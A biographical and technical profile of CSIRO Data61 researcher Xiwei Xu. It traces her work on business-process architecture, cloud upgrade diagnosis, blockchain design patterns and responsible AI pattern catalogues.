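# Xiwei Xu: from software architecture and blockchain to responsible AI at CSIRO's Data61

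## Who is Xiwei Xu, and what did she work on before blockchain?

Xiwei Xu, who also publishes as Sherry Xu, is a computer scientist in Sydney who works on software architecture. She is a Principal Research Scientist at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Her most cited papers are about blockchain, a shared, append-only record that many computers keep without having to trust one another or a central operator. Since about 2021 she has increasingly worked on AI, including responsible AI, which at Data61 means developing and using AI in line with ethical principles such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. According to her CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Sherry Xu*, she is also an adjunct professor at the University of Tasmania and an adjunct associate professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW).

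Xu worked at NICTA (National ICT Australia), a research centre funded by governments and industry, before it was succeeded by Data61. In *Problem Detection and Diagnosis under Sporadic Operations and Changes*, a talk to an industry working group, Zhu (2015) described NICTA as having five laboratories, 700 people (270 of them doctoral students) and about 90 million dollars a year. Data61 has around 850 staff and affiliates, according to InformIT's *Jon Whittle*, a publisher's page of author biographies.

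### What a software architect decides

A software architecture consists of the main parts of a system, the connections between them, and the design decisions that fix its overall properties. For example, a small theatre that sells tickets online might have a website, a payment service and a database of seats, and its architect must decide whether to keep one copy of the database or two. A second copy on another machine improves availability, because sales can continue if one machine breaks down. But the theatre has to pay for the extra machine, and sales take longer to confirm because the copies must first agree on the seat. Architects call properties of a whole system, such as availability, cost and speed, quality attributes, and much of their work is deciding how much of one to give up for another. Xu later did this for blockchain with two colleagues. *Architecture for Blockchain Applications*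 (Xu, Weber and Staples, 2019) devotes a whole part to cost, performance, security and availability.

Software architects also decide how the parts connect. If the theatre's website calls the payment service and waits for the reply, a slow bank freezes the site. If the website instead puts each order in a queue for the payment service to process when it can, the site stays quick, but customers learn only later whether their payment went through. The queue is a software connector, a part of an architecture through which other parts communicate, coordinate or share data. Engineers face this choice in many systems, so they have documented the queue as a design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, together with its context, benefits and drawbacks.

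### The thesis: business processes as web resources

Xu earned her doctorate at UNSW with the thesis *A resource-oriented architecture for business process systems*. The computer science bibliography dblp, which lists her as *Xiwei Xu 0001*, dates the thesis to 2011. Neither her CSIRO profile nor the biographies in her books list an earlier degree or the year she joined NICTA. She published her first papers in 2008 and is first author on all four of her papers from 2008 to 2010. In software engineering, the first author is by convention usually the person who did most of the work.

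A business process is the series of steps an organisation follows to get something done, such as taking a loan application from submission through a credit check to approval or refusal. One common way to automate a process was to write the whole sequence in a special language, such as the WS-BPEL standard, and have a central engine run it. On the web, by contrast, every item, or resource, has its own address, programs can do only a few standard things to it (fetch, create, change, delete), and what they fetch contains links to other resources.

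Combining the two gives loan application number 17 its own web address. A program that fetches this address receives the application's current state and links to the steps that the bank's rules allow next. The link for approval appears only after the applicant passes the credit check.

Cesare Pautasso of the University of Lugano, who later wrote about blockchain with Xu, was making a similar case for process software. Pautasso (2010) pointed out that WS-BPEL could not natively combine most existing web services of this kind, and argued that links were excellent for exposing a process's progress in a controlled way. In *BPM with REST*, Pautasso (2010) pressed the makers of process engines on whether users could bookmark a running process, email a colleague a link to a task, or get links to the tasks still left to do.

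The advantage of the design is that the outside program needs no copy of the rules. If the bank adds a fraud check, the links change and the program follows the new ones. The drawback is that the full sequence may no longer sit in one place where somebody can inspect it. The bank's server must still enforce the order, because a badly written program can call an address it has stored even when the link is missing. One of Xu's 2008 papers applied the idea to "ultra-large-scale systems", the term for systems too big for any single owner to control. In her blockchain work, she returned to the problem of how several organisations can run a process together with none of them in charge.

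### POD-Diagnosis: finding out why an upgrade went wrong

After her doctorate, Xu moved from studying business processes to studying the processes people follow to keep business software running. *POD-diagnosis* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) deals with errors that arise while operators are changing a live system on rented cloud servers. POD stands for process-oriented dependability. Xu and colleagues did the work in NICTA's software systems research group.

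Such errors can be expensive. Zhu's example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes through a botched upgrade. Errors were also getting harder to avoid because companies had begun to change their software all the time. Zhu cited the online marketplace Etsy, which made 25 full deployments a day. Ordinary monitoring is of little use during an upgrade because it compares the system with a baseline of normal behaviour, while an upgrade takes servers down and brings them back by design. Operators get so many alerts that they ignore them or switch the monitoring off until the upgrade is over. Cloud customers have the further problem that they can see and control only what their provider allows, according to CSIRO's web page for the project, *Process-Oriented Dependability*.

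The standard case is a rolling upgrade. A hundred servers run version 1 of a program, and the operator replaces them ten at a time so the service never stops. For each old server, the upgrade tool takes it off the load balancer (the part that shares out incoming requests), shuts it down, waits for the cloud to start a replacement with version 2, and registers the replacement with the load balancer. POD-Diagnosis treats this sequence as a process, like the handling of a loan application, and works from an explicit model of it. By 2015 the team could derive such a model from old logs. Software grouped similar log lines, ignoring details such as times and server numbers, an operator named the groups, and a process-mining algorithm worked out their usual order.

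While an upgrade is running, a checking service compares each new log line with the steps in the model. A line is "fit" if its step is allowed at that point and "unfit" if its step is known but out of order. The service raises an alert for unfit lines and for lines that match no step or match a known error. Zhu gives the example of the sequence remove, terminate, wait, terminate. The last step is unfit because the tool is shutting down another server before the replacement for the previous one has come up.

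A log records what the upgrade tool attempted, which may differ from what happened. So the model's steps also have assertions attached, which state the condition the cloud should be in by then, and the software tests these by querying the provider directly. Some assertions are narrow, such as that a particular server has terminated, while others cover the whole system, such as that *n* servers are now running version 2.

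If either kind of check fails, the software uses a fault tree, a diagram with the observed error at the top and its possible causes on the branches below. For example, if the new servers are running the wrong version, somebody may have altered the launch settings halfway through, or the upgrade may have started from the wrong machine image. The software rules out some branches based on the step at which the error appeared. It then runs small tests on the others on demand, again by querying the provider, until it finds a cause.

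The team tested this on rolling upgrades in Amazon's cloud while running other operations to cause interference. They injected 160 faults and detected all of them, along with 46 disturbances caused by the concurrent operations. Precision was 91.95%, so about one alarm in twelve was false. The diagnosis was right for 96.55% of the correctly detected faults.

Those results are strong for a setting in which ordinary monitoring does badly, but the team chose and planted the faults itself and tested only one kind of operation on one provider's platform. The main limitation, which Zhu described in his 2015 talk, is that the diagnosis can find only causes that someone has already added to the fault tree. Detection is less limited, because a skipped or unfinished step shows up in the logs whatever its cause.

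The group then converted the fault trees into Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to the possible causes and update them after each test. Data61's project poster, *POD-Detection & POD-Diagnosis*, explains that this let the software order its tests by likelihood, impact and time. Xu is first author of the 2015 paper on this method and of another from the same year on suppressing false alarms. POD was a group effort, and Ingo Weber is first author of the work on tools for discovering and displaying processes, while Min Fu is first author of the work on recovery after a failure. CSIRO released the source code of two components, the log checker and the assertion checker.

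### Colleagues and posts

Liming Zhu has written with Xu since her first paper. He received his doctorate from UNSW in 2007, worked at NICTA from 2006 to 2015, later headed Data61 and is now a research director at CSIRO, according to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*. Weber, who came to Australia from SAP Research in Germany, began publishing with Xu in 2013 and later took a chair at TU Berlin. Qinghua Lu, another UNSW graduate, has written with Xu since 2012 and went on to lead Data61's responsible AI science team. Jon Whittle, a former dean of information technology at Monash University, wrote a 2023 book on responsible AI with Lu, Zhu and Xu. He was director of Data61 when InformIT published the four writers' biographies.

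Xu's career progression is easy to misdate because most of the evidence comes from author biographies and two different groups are involved. In 2019 she was a research scientist in Data61's Architecture and Analytics Platforms team and a conjoint lecturer at UNSW. Weber led the team then, according to the biographies in *Architecture for Blockchain Applications*. The team worked on blockchain, data analytics and business processes. CSIRO's team page, *Architecture and Analytics Platforms*, which includes publications up to June 2020, lists Shiping Chen as the contact. In a July 2021 interview for CSIRO's blog, Donnellan (2021) introduced Xu as a senior researcher in the team.

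Undated author notes by Xu, Weber and Staples describe her as a senior research scientist and refer to Weber's leadership of the CSIRO team in the past tense. They list more than 4,400 citations for her, compared with 4,139 in the interview, so they were probably written soon after it. Only InformIT's biographies, from 2023 or later, describe her as a principal research scientist and leader of the software systems group. The NICTA group that produced POD-Diagnosis had the same name. None of these sources describes her as leading the platforms team, and CSIRO's current profile doesn't list her as leading any group.

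### A ranking, and how she picks problems

Donnellan interviewed Xu after a bibliometric assessment in the *Journal of Systems and Software* placed her among the most impactful software engineering scholars of 2013 to 2020. CSIRO and InformIT both put her fourth in the world. Xu told Donnellan that the assessment sorted scholars by research age into early-stage, consolidator and experienced groups, then measured impact by average citations per year over the period. She was in the consolidator group, for people whose first peer-reviewed papers appeared between 2005 and 2009. She therefore seems to rank fourth among researchers of about her own seniority. That is still high, but it doesn't put her ahead of nearly everyone in the field. Xu also said that her high-impact papers were team work, so their citations don't measure her contribution alone.

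Her advice was to choose problems by assuming that the current problem has been solved, or that a new technology has already spread, and asking what industry will struggle with then. The first papers to lay out the concepts for such a problem can have very high impact, she said, whereas it is "hard to have impact if it is incremental research on widely recognised problems". She also recommended working with renowned scholars, who normally know what is coming. She described a loop with Lu in which industry projects, such as a blockchain-based system for certifying hydrogen, supplied the problems for their next research. Her newest direction, still at an early stage, was software engineering for machine learning.

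Xu's record fits this advice fairly well, although such advice comes from people whose predictions proved right, and we rarely hear from researchers who prepared for a technology that never arrived. POD-Diagnosis addressed a problem that cloud operators already had. The 2014 paper has 44 citations in Scopus, a small number compared with her total. She started work on blockchain in 2015, while she was still publishing on POD.

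## What did she contribute to the design of blockchain systems?

A blockchain stores transactions in blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short string computed from data of any size, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. So if somebody alters an old transaction, the hashes stop matching from that block onwards. The other computers in the network keep their own unaltered copies unless the operators of a majority collude. Bitcoin records payments this way. Ethereum and other later blockchains also store and run programs, known as smart contracts. Computers across the network run the same program on the same inputs, so no single operator can change the outcome. An escrow contract, for example, holds a buyer's money and releases it to the seller once the conditions in its code are met.

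Xu treated a blockchain as one part of a larger system, alongside ordinary databases and company software. Her papers examine what the blockchain contributes to that system and what drawbacks it brings.

### The blockchain as a connector

Xu, Pautasso and colleagues (2016), in *The Blockchain as a Software Connector*, added the blockchain to the connectors that software architects could choose from, such as the queue between a theatre's website and its payment service. Connectors can offer four kinds of service, and Xu and colleagues found that a blockchain offers three. It provides communication, because a transaction can carry a small piece of data from one program to others. It provides coordination, because a transaction can call a function in a smart contract to start the next step. It also provides facilitation, which means helping programs deal with one another, for example by checking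 transactions, settling payments and managing permissions. They did not list the fourth service, conversion, which means translating between incompatible interfaces.

The closest conventional alternative to a blockchain is a shared database. If three companies share a database, someone has to host it, and the host can edit past orders. On a blockchain, participants can only add transactions. Each peer holds a full copy, a majority must agree on the outcome of every transaction, and the whole network enforces the same rules.

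All this checking and copying makes a public blockchain slow and expensive. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues gave its capacity as 3 to 20 transactions a second, compared with about 2,000 for Visa. Storing a kilobyte on Ethereum cost around $0.32, so a megabyte would have cost more than $300. These figures are from 2016, but they result from a design in which every peer has to store and check everything. Privacy is poor too, because anyone can join a public network and read its data.

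An architect can make a blockchain faster and cheaper by admitting only approved members to the network. According to the slides, however, records on such a "permissioned" chain are easier to reverse. The architect therefore gives up some of the protection that justified using a blockchain.

Xu is the first of the paper's seven authors. Its evidence was the team's experience in several projects, including a registry of open data, a system for negotiating legal contracts, and smart meters. That experience is enough to show which trade-offs arise, but not how often a blockchain is the best choice. In 2026 the International Conference on Software Architecture (ICSA) named the paper the most influential of its 2016 edition. The conference shortlists the five most cited papers from ten years before, and three committee members from industry vote on their practical impact.

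### Running a supply chain with nobody in charge

Xu then returned to business processes, the subject of her thesis. Weber, Xu and colleagues built the first system for running a process between companies on a blockchain, which they described in *Untrusted business process monitoring and execution using blockchain* (2016). The same six people described it more fully in a technical report, *Using Blockchain to Enable Untrusted Business Process Monitoring and Execution*. Weber is the first author of both and Xu is the second.

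Their main example has five companies. A bulk buyer orders goods from a manufacturer, which orders materials through a middleman. The middleman passes the order to a supplier and books a carrier. The materials arrive three days late, with eight pallets instead of ten. The supplier insists that this is what the middleman ordered, the middleman blames the supplier, and the manufacturer refuses the delivery, so somebody owes the carrier compensation. If each company keeps its own records, any of them could have changed those records afterward.

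The system starts from a diagram of the process in BPMN, a standard notation. A translator program reads the diagram and determines which steps to switch on or off after each step is complete. It then generates a smart contract in which each step is a function with a true-or-false flag that shows whether the step is currently allowed.

A "factory" contract creates a new contract for each order, and the five companies register their roles and public keys. At this point only the step "order goods" is on. The buyer signs its order with its private key and sends it as a transaction. The contract checks that the step is on, logs the message, switches the step off and switches on the manufacturer's order for supplies. If the carrier tried to report a delivery now, the contract would reject the message and broadcast an alert. Once the manufacturer has ordered, the contract switches on two steps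 together, because the middleman may contact the supplier and the carrier in either order. The carrier can request details from the supplier only after the middleman has contacted both.

POD-Diagnosis had also compared events with a process model, but it read a tool's logs after the tool had acted. In the blockchain design, an out-of-order message never advances the shared process.

Smart contracts can't call outside software, so each company runs a "trigger", a program that passes messages between its own systems and the blockchain. The trigger holds the company's private key, so whoever controls the trigger can act in the company's name. Weber and colleagues therefore assumed that each company would run its own. If all five shared one trigger, they would again have to trust a central party. The companies also don't have to trust whoever set up the contract, because each can run the translator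 on the agreed diagram and check that the result matches the code on the blockchain.

In the dispute over the pallets, anyone can look up the middleman's original signed order and see whether it was for eight or ten. The contract can also hold the manufacturer's payment in escrow until the manufacturer and the carrier both confirm delivery. But it cannot count pallets, so if the two disagree about what arrived, the money stays in escrow unless the companies wrote a rule for that case beforehand, such as a refund if the middleman agrees to one.

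The team tested the system on this supply chain and on processes for managing incidents and insurance claims. They took the permitted sequences of messages and randomly added, removed or swapped events. For the supply chain, the contracts accepted all 5 valid sequences and rejected all 57 invalid ones. For insurance claims, the most complex of the three processes, they accepted all 17 valid sequences and rejected all 262 invalid ones. Weber and colleagues had expected perfect scores, since any mistake would have meant a serious fault in the method or the code. The tests show that the translation works on these processes, but not whether companies would want to use it.

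The team created more than 500 contracts and ran more than 8,000 transactions, nearly all on a private blockchain where transactions were free. They ran 32 process instances, with 256 transactions, on public Ethereum. One run of the incident process, including payments and data handling, cost 0.0347 ether on average, or about 40 US cents when an ether was worth less than $12. The median delay for a message was 23 seconds on public Ethereum and 2.8 seconds on a private chain that the team had modified to produce blocks faster. Both delays are upper bounds, because the test script sent each message just after a block had closed, when the wait is longest.

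A delay of 23 seconds hardly matters to a supply chain that works in days, but Weber and colleagues expected it to rule out uses such as automated financial trading. Privacy is harder to fix. Companies can encrypt the contents of their messages, but the state of the process stays visible because the contract has to read it. A competitor who knows which account belongs to whom can see who is trading with whom, and how often. A company can hide this by opening a new account for every order, but then it can't build a reputation on the blockchain.

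According to the BPM Conference's *Awards* page, the paper won the Test-of-Time Award at the 2025 Conference on Business Process Management. It has 490 citations in Scopus. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), where Weber now works, credits it with starting a new research direction. A university has reason to praise its own staff, but the conference's records support the claim. Its Blockchain Forum has given a best-paper award in most years since 2019, and Xu shared the 2024 award for a paper on upgrading smart contracts so that business processes can change.

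### From a taxonomy to patterns

By 2017, architects who wanted to use a blockchain had to choose among many variants with little product data to guide them. In *A Taxonomy of Blockchain-Based Systems for Architecture Design*, Xu, Weber and colleagues (2017) set out the differences that matter for a design and how they affect its quality attributes. These differences include who may take part. Anyone can join a public blockchain, a group of organisations runs a consortium blockchain, and a single organisation controls who writes to a private one. Moving from public to private usually makes a system faster but more dependent on its operator.

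A taxonomy helps designers choose a blockchain, but they still have to build something around it. Xu was first author of a 2018 collection of design patterns for doing this. The latest version, *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (Xu, Pautasso and colleagues, 2025), has 19 patterns: four for exchanges with the outside world, four for data management, four for security, five for the structure of smart contracts and two for the way users interact with an application. Each entry also lists the pattern's known uses and the quality attributes that conflict.

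**Off-chain data storage** is a pattern for data too large or too expensive to put on a blockchain. Suppose a grain buyer wants proof that nobody has altered a 5-megabyte inspection report. The report would have been too large for an Ethereum transaction, and storing it there would have cost about $1,600 at the 2016 price. Instead, the inspector keeps the report in ordinary storage and puts only its hash on the blockchain, perhaps with a link to the file. The common SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the report. To check a copy later, the buyer computes its hash and compares it with the one on the blockchain.

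The blockchain now protects the hash, and the hash reveals any change to the report. But it can't reverse a change or restore a lost file, and the companies still need another way to share the file. So the inspector has to keep backups and control access, as with any other document. A service called Proof-of-Existence uses the pattern to show that a document existed at a certain time.

**The oracle** supplies a smart contract with data from outside its blockchain, which the contract can't access itself. For example, a contract might pay a farmer if less than 10 millimetres of rain falls in June. The farmer and the insurer agree on an oracle, a trusted service that reads the rainfall from a weather station and submits it in a signed transaction. The computers in the network check the signature and run the contract on that figure, but they can't check whether the figure is right.

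A single oracle is cheap and quick, but the contract can't proceed if the oracle fails, and it pays the wrong person if the oracle's report is false. The weather service might also correct its reading after the payment has gone through. The decentralised version of the pattern combines reports from several oracles by vote. That protects against one faulty oracle, but each additional oracle costs money, and a unanimous vote has to wait for the slowest. The majority can still be wrong, such as when all the oracles read the same broken gauge. Xu and colleagues also state that using several oracles extends trust from one outsider to a group.

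By 2021 Xu and other Data61 researchers had also written pattern collections for payments, digital identity and moving data between blockchains. Xu, Bandara and colleagues (2021) turned the collections into flow charts in *A Decision Model for Choosing Patterns in Blockchain-Based Applications* to help designers choose among them. Each chart starts from a design goal and branches to suitable patterns, with plus and minus signs for the qualities that each pattern improves or harms. The farmer's insurer, for example, would ask whether everyone trusts one source of rainfall data. If so, a single oracle is enough. Otherwise, several oracles with a vote make more sense.

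According to CSIRO's *Decision Models* page, the team took most of the paths and signs from the pattern descriptions and filled gaps from its own experience. The evaluation also relied on judgement. *Decision Models for Selecting Architecture Patterns and Strategies in Quantum Software Systems* (2025), which treats the model as an important predecessor, says the model was validated through expert feedback. Experts can say whether a chart is clear and matches what they know, but testing whether it leads to better systems would require comparing designs made with and without it.

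There is a similar doubt about the patterns themselves. *Decision process for blockchain architectures based on requirements* (2021), published three years after Xu's first collection of patterns, claims that no field-tested architectural pattern for blockchain existed yet. That seems too strong, since her collection names real systems that use each pattern. But a known use shows only that someone has built the pattern, and CSIRO warns on its *Resources* page that the examples aren't necessarily the best implementations.

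### The 2019 book

*Architecture for Blockchain Applications*, which Xu wrote with Weber and Mark Staples, brings most of this work together. Its first part introduces the main blockchain platforms and the taxonomy. The second covers design, including when a blockchain is suitable, a catalogue of 15 patterns and the generation of smart contracts from models. The third covers quality attributes, and the fourth consists of case studies. Xu and her co-authors kept the mathematics to a minimum because they were writing for developers, architects and chief information officers. Xu also designed a blockchain course at UNSW around the book, and its companion website offers materials from courses.

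The three case studies differ in how much they need a blockchain. SecureVote built a voting system for holders of blockchain tokens, whose holdings are already on a blockchain. AgriDigital, an Australian company, ran a pilot that transferred ownership of grain in exchange for payment and traced organic oats through the supply chain. originChain, a pilot system for tracing food imported into China, looks like the weakest case because the company behind it is an independent traceability firm, the kind of trusted third party that a blockchain is supposed to replace. Using a blockchain there makes sense mainly if customers want protection against the firm altering its own records.

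Food tracing also has a limit that Xu and colleagues list in their pattern collection. A blockchain can protect a token that represents a tonne of oats, but it can't establish that the oats are organic, or that they exist. A court order or a bankruptcy can also change who owns the oats without any transaction on the blockchain.

### When a database will do

Many software engineers doubt that most proposed applications need a blockchain, since a database is faster, cheaper and easier to correct. Xu largely accepts this argument in her work. The book treats conventional components as real alternatives, and the papers behind it suggest what to ask before choosing: whether several organisations need to share the record, whether there is nobody they would all trust to keep it, whether they can tolerate the delay, and whether they can let the other members of the network see some of their activity.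 A company that wants a tamper-resistant log of its own sales doesn't meet the first condition, because no other organisation needs to share the record.

The team also modelled and compared the costs of running a business process on public Ethereum and on Amazon's Simple Workflow Service, in *Comparing Blockchain and Cloud Services for Business Process Execution* (Rimba, Tran and colleagues, 2017). Xu was the last of six authors. The longer journal version is called *Quantifying the Cost of Distrust*. The title suits the comparison because Amazon's service does the same job for companies willing to rely on Amazon and on whoever holds the account. Companies that pay more to use Ethereum are paying to avoid relying on either, which is worth little if they already trust both.

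Research from outside the group also supports the sceptics. Wöhrer and Zdun, in *Architectural Design Decisions for Blockchain-Based Applications*, found that most design decisions stem from the need to make up for blockchain's weaknesses with centralised elements, and concluded that hybrid systems are often best. Xu's patterns take a similar approach, keeping files in ordinary storage and getting facts from trusted oracles. But each centralised element is another party to trust, and a design with enough of them no longer has a reason to use a blockchain.

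That leaves a fairly narrow set of uses, in which rivals need a common record and a dispute would cost far more than the fees. At the 2016 price, a 40-cent fee was negligible compared with the cost of a dispute over missing pallets. It would have been absurd for a Wi-Fi hotspot that charges a few cents at a time, so Xu and colleagues recommend making those payments off the blockchain and recording only the occasional settlement on it.

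## How did she and her colleagues turn AI ethics principles into engineering practice?

### From blockchain to machine learning

Xu's early work on responsible AI still used blockchains. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but privacy rules stop them from pooling their patients' images. With federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016, each hospital keeps its images, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends a central server only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages these into a shared model and sends it back for the next round.

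This makes a bad result hard to trace. If the shared model keeps missing COVID-19, outsiders can't see which images a hospital used or whether its parameters made the average worse. In *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture*, Lo, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed this by adding a smart contract that works as a register. In every round, each hospital records an encrypted hash of its model there, along with a hash that identifies the version of its data, and the server records a hash of the averaged model. The models stay in ordinary databases, following Xu's off-chain storage pattern, because they proved too large when the team tried putting them on the blockchain. An auditor can later establish which hospital supplied which model and check that nobody has altered the file since.

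The register is weaker on data than on models. A "data version" in this design is a timestamp and the dataset's size, so its hash doesn't depend on what the images show. A hospital could swap its X-rays for fakes of the same total size and record the same entry. Even a hash of the images themselves wouldn't show that they were genuine, just as food tracing can't show that oats are organic.

The team also wanted to make the model fairer. Of the 21,220 X-rays, 10,210 showed normal lungs and only 1,347 showed pneumonia, so a model trained on them tends to predict "normal". To correct this, each hospital gives every image in class *k* the weight *w_k* = *N* / *s_k*, where *N* is the number of images in a common test set and *s_k* is the number of those in class *k*. The test set had 5,305 images, of which 2,541 were normal and 324 showed pneumonia. The weights are about 2.1 for normal images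 and 16.4 for pneumonia, so training is nearly eight times as likely to draw a given pneumonia image as a given normal one.

Lo and colleagues compared training with and without the weights six times, using two kinds of neural network. Test accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell by 2.3 percentage points in the other. One gain was 11.5 points, but three were smaller than 0.6. On a second test set with 900 images per class, the weighted model identified more COVID-19 cases. However, the first test set had only 324 pneumonia images, so the other pneumonia images in the second must have come from another source or from the hospitals' training data, which would make the test easier. "Fairness" here means balance between diseases, whereas Australia's ethics principles use the word for avoiding unfair discrimination against people.

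Xu is the fifth of the paper's seven authors, and other groups had already combined blockchain and federated learning. The combination later became common enough for *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) to describe it as a distinct class of systems.

Xu led a short paper on a related problem after telling Donnellan in 2021 that machine learning was her new direction. Unlike a conventional program, a machine learning model changes when somebody retrains it on new data as well as when somebody edits its code. A team that keeps old versions only of its code may be unable to work out why last month's model behaved differently. In *Dependency Tracking for Risk Mitigation in Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed using a blockchain to record how models and their datasets change together, while balancing the overhead of tracking against the risks. The published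 version is two pages long, according to dblp, so it is better evidence of what she was working on than of how well the system works. The design makes sense mainly when the data and models come from several companies, judging by the conditions for using a blockchain in her own research.

### Why principles don't tell engineers what to build

By 2021, companies, governments and research institutions had issued nearly a hundred sets of AI ethics principles. Australia's set has eight: wellbeing (human, social and environmental), human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Contestability means people have a timely way to challenge what a system does to them.

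Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, argued that AI ethics principles are too abstract to build from. An engineer who reads that AI should respect "human rights, diversity, and the autonomy of individuals" doesn't know which component to add or what to test. Other researchers had developed algorithms with mathematical guarantees, but these covered only the few properties that can be put into equations, mainly privacy and fairness, and had little connection to the rest of software development.

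They gave two main reasons for the gap. AI is a young field without medicine's professional norms, legal duties to the people it serves, or proven methods for turning principles into practice. AI systems are also meant to find their own way to a goal, so Zhu and colleagues considered it impossible, not just hard, for designers to list in advance every side effect to avoid. No single safeguard can therefore guarantee a good outcome, and they recommended combining many that each reduce the risk, including monitoring after release.

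They treated the first five principles as quality attributes, which engineers design for and trade off like speed or cost. The last three became functions that somebody has to provide, such as a channel for complaints. Treating principles as quality attributes works well for reliability, which engineers have measured for decades, but less well for wellbeing and human-centred values. The chapter concedes that it is hard to establish whether a system has satisfied those two.

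Zhu and colleagues also separated trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is how likely a system is to behave as a person wants, and trust is that person's estimate of the likelihood. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, so developers have to improve the system and give people evidence they can understand.

They illustrated this with a Data61 project in which farmers contributed data to a federated model for predicting crop yields. The farmers found the encryption and privacy guarantees hard to follow, but they accepted the system because they trusted the research team and understood that their data never left the local server. Looking back, Zhu and colleagues also found gaps in the project. Farmers could withdraw and have their data deleted, but the model already trained on that data would not change immediately. Wellbeing was a general goal, but the project had no measure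 for it, and no specific role was accountable for the results.

### What CSIRO's AI developers said

In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) asked whether other developers had similar problems. From February to April 2021 they interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO: ten in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Twelve led a team or group. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and ethics, asked about the ethical issues in each person's projects. The interviews lasted 22 to 59 minutes, and the team stopped when new interviews added no new information.

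Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in ten, contestability in eight and human-centred values in only three. All the interviewees had received a summary of the eight principles beforehand, so the low counts don't mean they had never heard of the principles they mentioned less often.

Teams that assessed ethical risk tended to do so only once during development, even though the system might keep learning afterwards. They often stated ethical requirements as aims that nobody could check. For example, one interviewee felt good about a project to forecast grass yields because it would help the environment. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other, without asking the people affected to decide. Much of the work was also manual; one team had to go through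 its footage to make sure that no frame contained a person.

The interviewees disagreed on what responsible development requires. One saw no need for explanations once a system works most of the time. Another's team had sometimes chosen a model that performed slightly worse because they could explain its predictions.

Lu and colleagues believed their findings apply to most AI development teams. That is doubtful, because all the interviewees worked for one public agency and most mainly did research projects. A company releasing a consumer product may have better or worse habits. The findings are more convincing as a list of problems that occur even among people who know the principles and have time to discuss them.

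### The pattern catalogue

The interview study ended with a first set of patterns for responsible AI. The group then reviewed the research literature for *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) and sorted the work ahead into three areas: governance, development processes and system design. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) sorted the patterns in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* into the same three areas. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the catalogue in 2024.

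Lu and colleagues collected most of these practices from existing work. They searched five academic databases, and Google for material from companies and governments, up to 31 July 2022. Their search terms combined words for AI, words for responsibility drawn from the Australian principles, and words such as "tool" or "process". They excluded work that dealt only with principles or only with algorithms. They started with each database's most cited paper on responsible AI and on each principle, where there was one, and followed the references from there. They read the first ten pages of Google results.

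This left 205 academic items and 69 others. Lu and colleagues then looked for recurring solutions. For example, several papers used federated learning to protect privacy, so "federated learner" became a pattern. The method finds popular practices well, but citations and Google rankings favour well-known organisations, and a practice that a company tried and quietly dropped is unlikely to appear.

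The paper describes 55 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for processes and 14 for products. Some of the same researchers later counted 63, with the extra eight all in the product group. The full entries have much the same format as those in Xu's blockchain collections, which includes known uses.

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays and moves patients with suspected pneumonia up the radiologist's queue. One pattern from each group would work as follows.

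The hospital's managers could start with a governance pattern called the bill of materials, in which the supplier must list every component in the software, along with its version, its supplier and the other components it depends on. If researchers later find a fault in an image-processing library, the hospital can check within minutes whether its software uses that library. The list has to be updated whenever the software changes, and it doesn't show whether the components are any good.

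During development, the supplier could use a process pattern called the verifiable ethical requirement, which turns "the software must be fair" into a testable condition. For example, the share of pneumonia cases the software misses must not differ by more than two percentage points between men and women. Testers can then reject a version that fails. The catalogue recommends revising or removing any ethical requirement that can't be checked. This keeps empty promises out of the specification, but it also gives developers a reason to drop the values that are hardest to measure. Human-centred values, which the interviewees seldom mentioned, are the most likely to be dropped.

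The product pattern is the AI mode switcher. It lets the radiologists turn the AI off, or have it suggest an order for the queue that a person must approve. A built-in guard can restrict the software to the conditions it was made for, such as adult patients. If monitoring shows that the AI has begun to miss more cases among women, the staff switch it off and return to the old queue while the supplier uses the bill of materials to look for a component that changed. The hospital therefore has to keep the old procedure working. In the interview study, a developer of autonomous drones pointed out that the switch itself can fail, since a pilot may flick it when the radio link is down.

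### Who led the work

Lu is first author and Xu third on the catalogue, the main interview study and the roadmap. The six people who wrote the catalogue also wrote a second interview paper, *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), on which Xu is fourth. Zhu is first author of the 2021 chapter and Xu second. Xu led only one of the works described here, the dependency paper. She also edited the proceedings of a 2022 workshop on software engineering for responsible AI with Lu, Zhu and John Grundy.

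The catalogue is similar in style to Xu's blockchain work, and she had specialised in patterns since 2018. But Lu had written several of the blockchain pattern collections with her, so the style doesn't show whether Xu or Lu brought it to responsible AI. The author lists suggest that Xu was a regular contributor to a programme that Lu led.

The group's book for practitioners, *Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), lists Xu last of its four authors and includes an overview of the catalogue. Its publisher calls it the first practical guide to the subject.

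### Trying the catalogue on a chatbot

In *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023), Lu, Luo and colleagues applied the catalogue to a commercial development process. They divided the process of building a customer-service chatbot with IBM's Watson Assistant into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and matched the risks at each stage to patterns from the catalogue. Luo worked at the Australian bank Westpac, and another co-author worked at the software company Atlassian.

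In the planning stage, for example, a team can collect "ethical user stories", short statements of what a particular user needs. One story describes an Indigenous customer who wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a requirement that every response be available in both, and testers check it before release.

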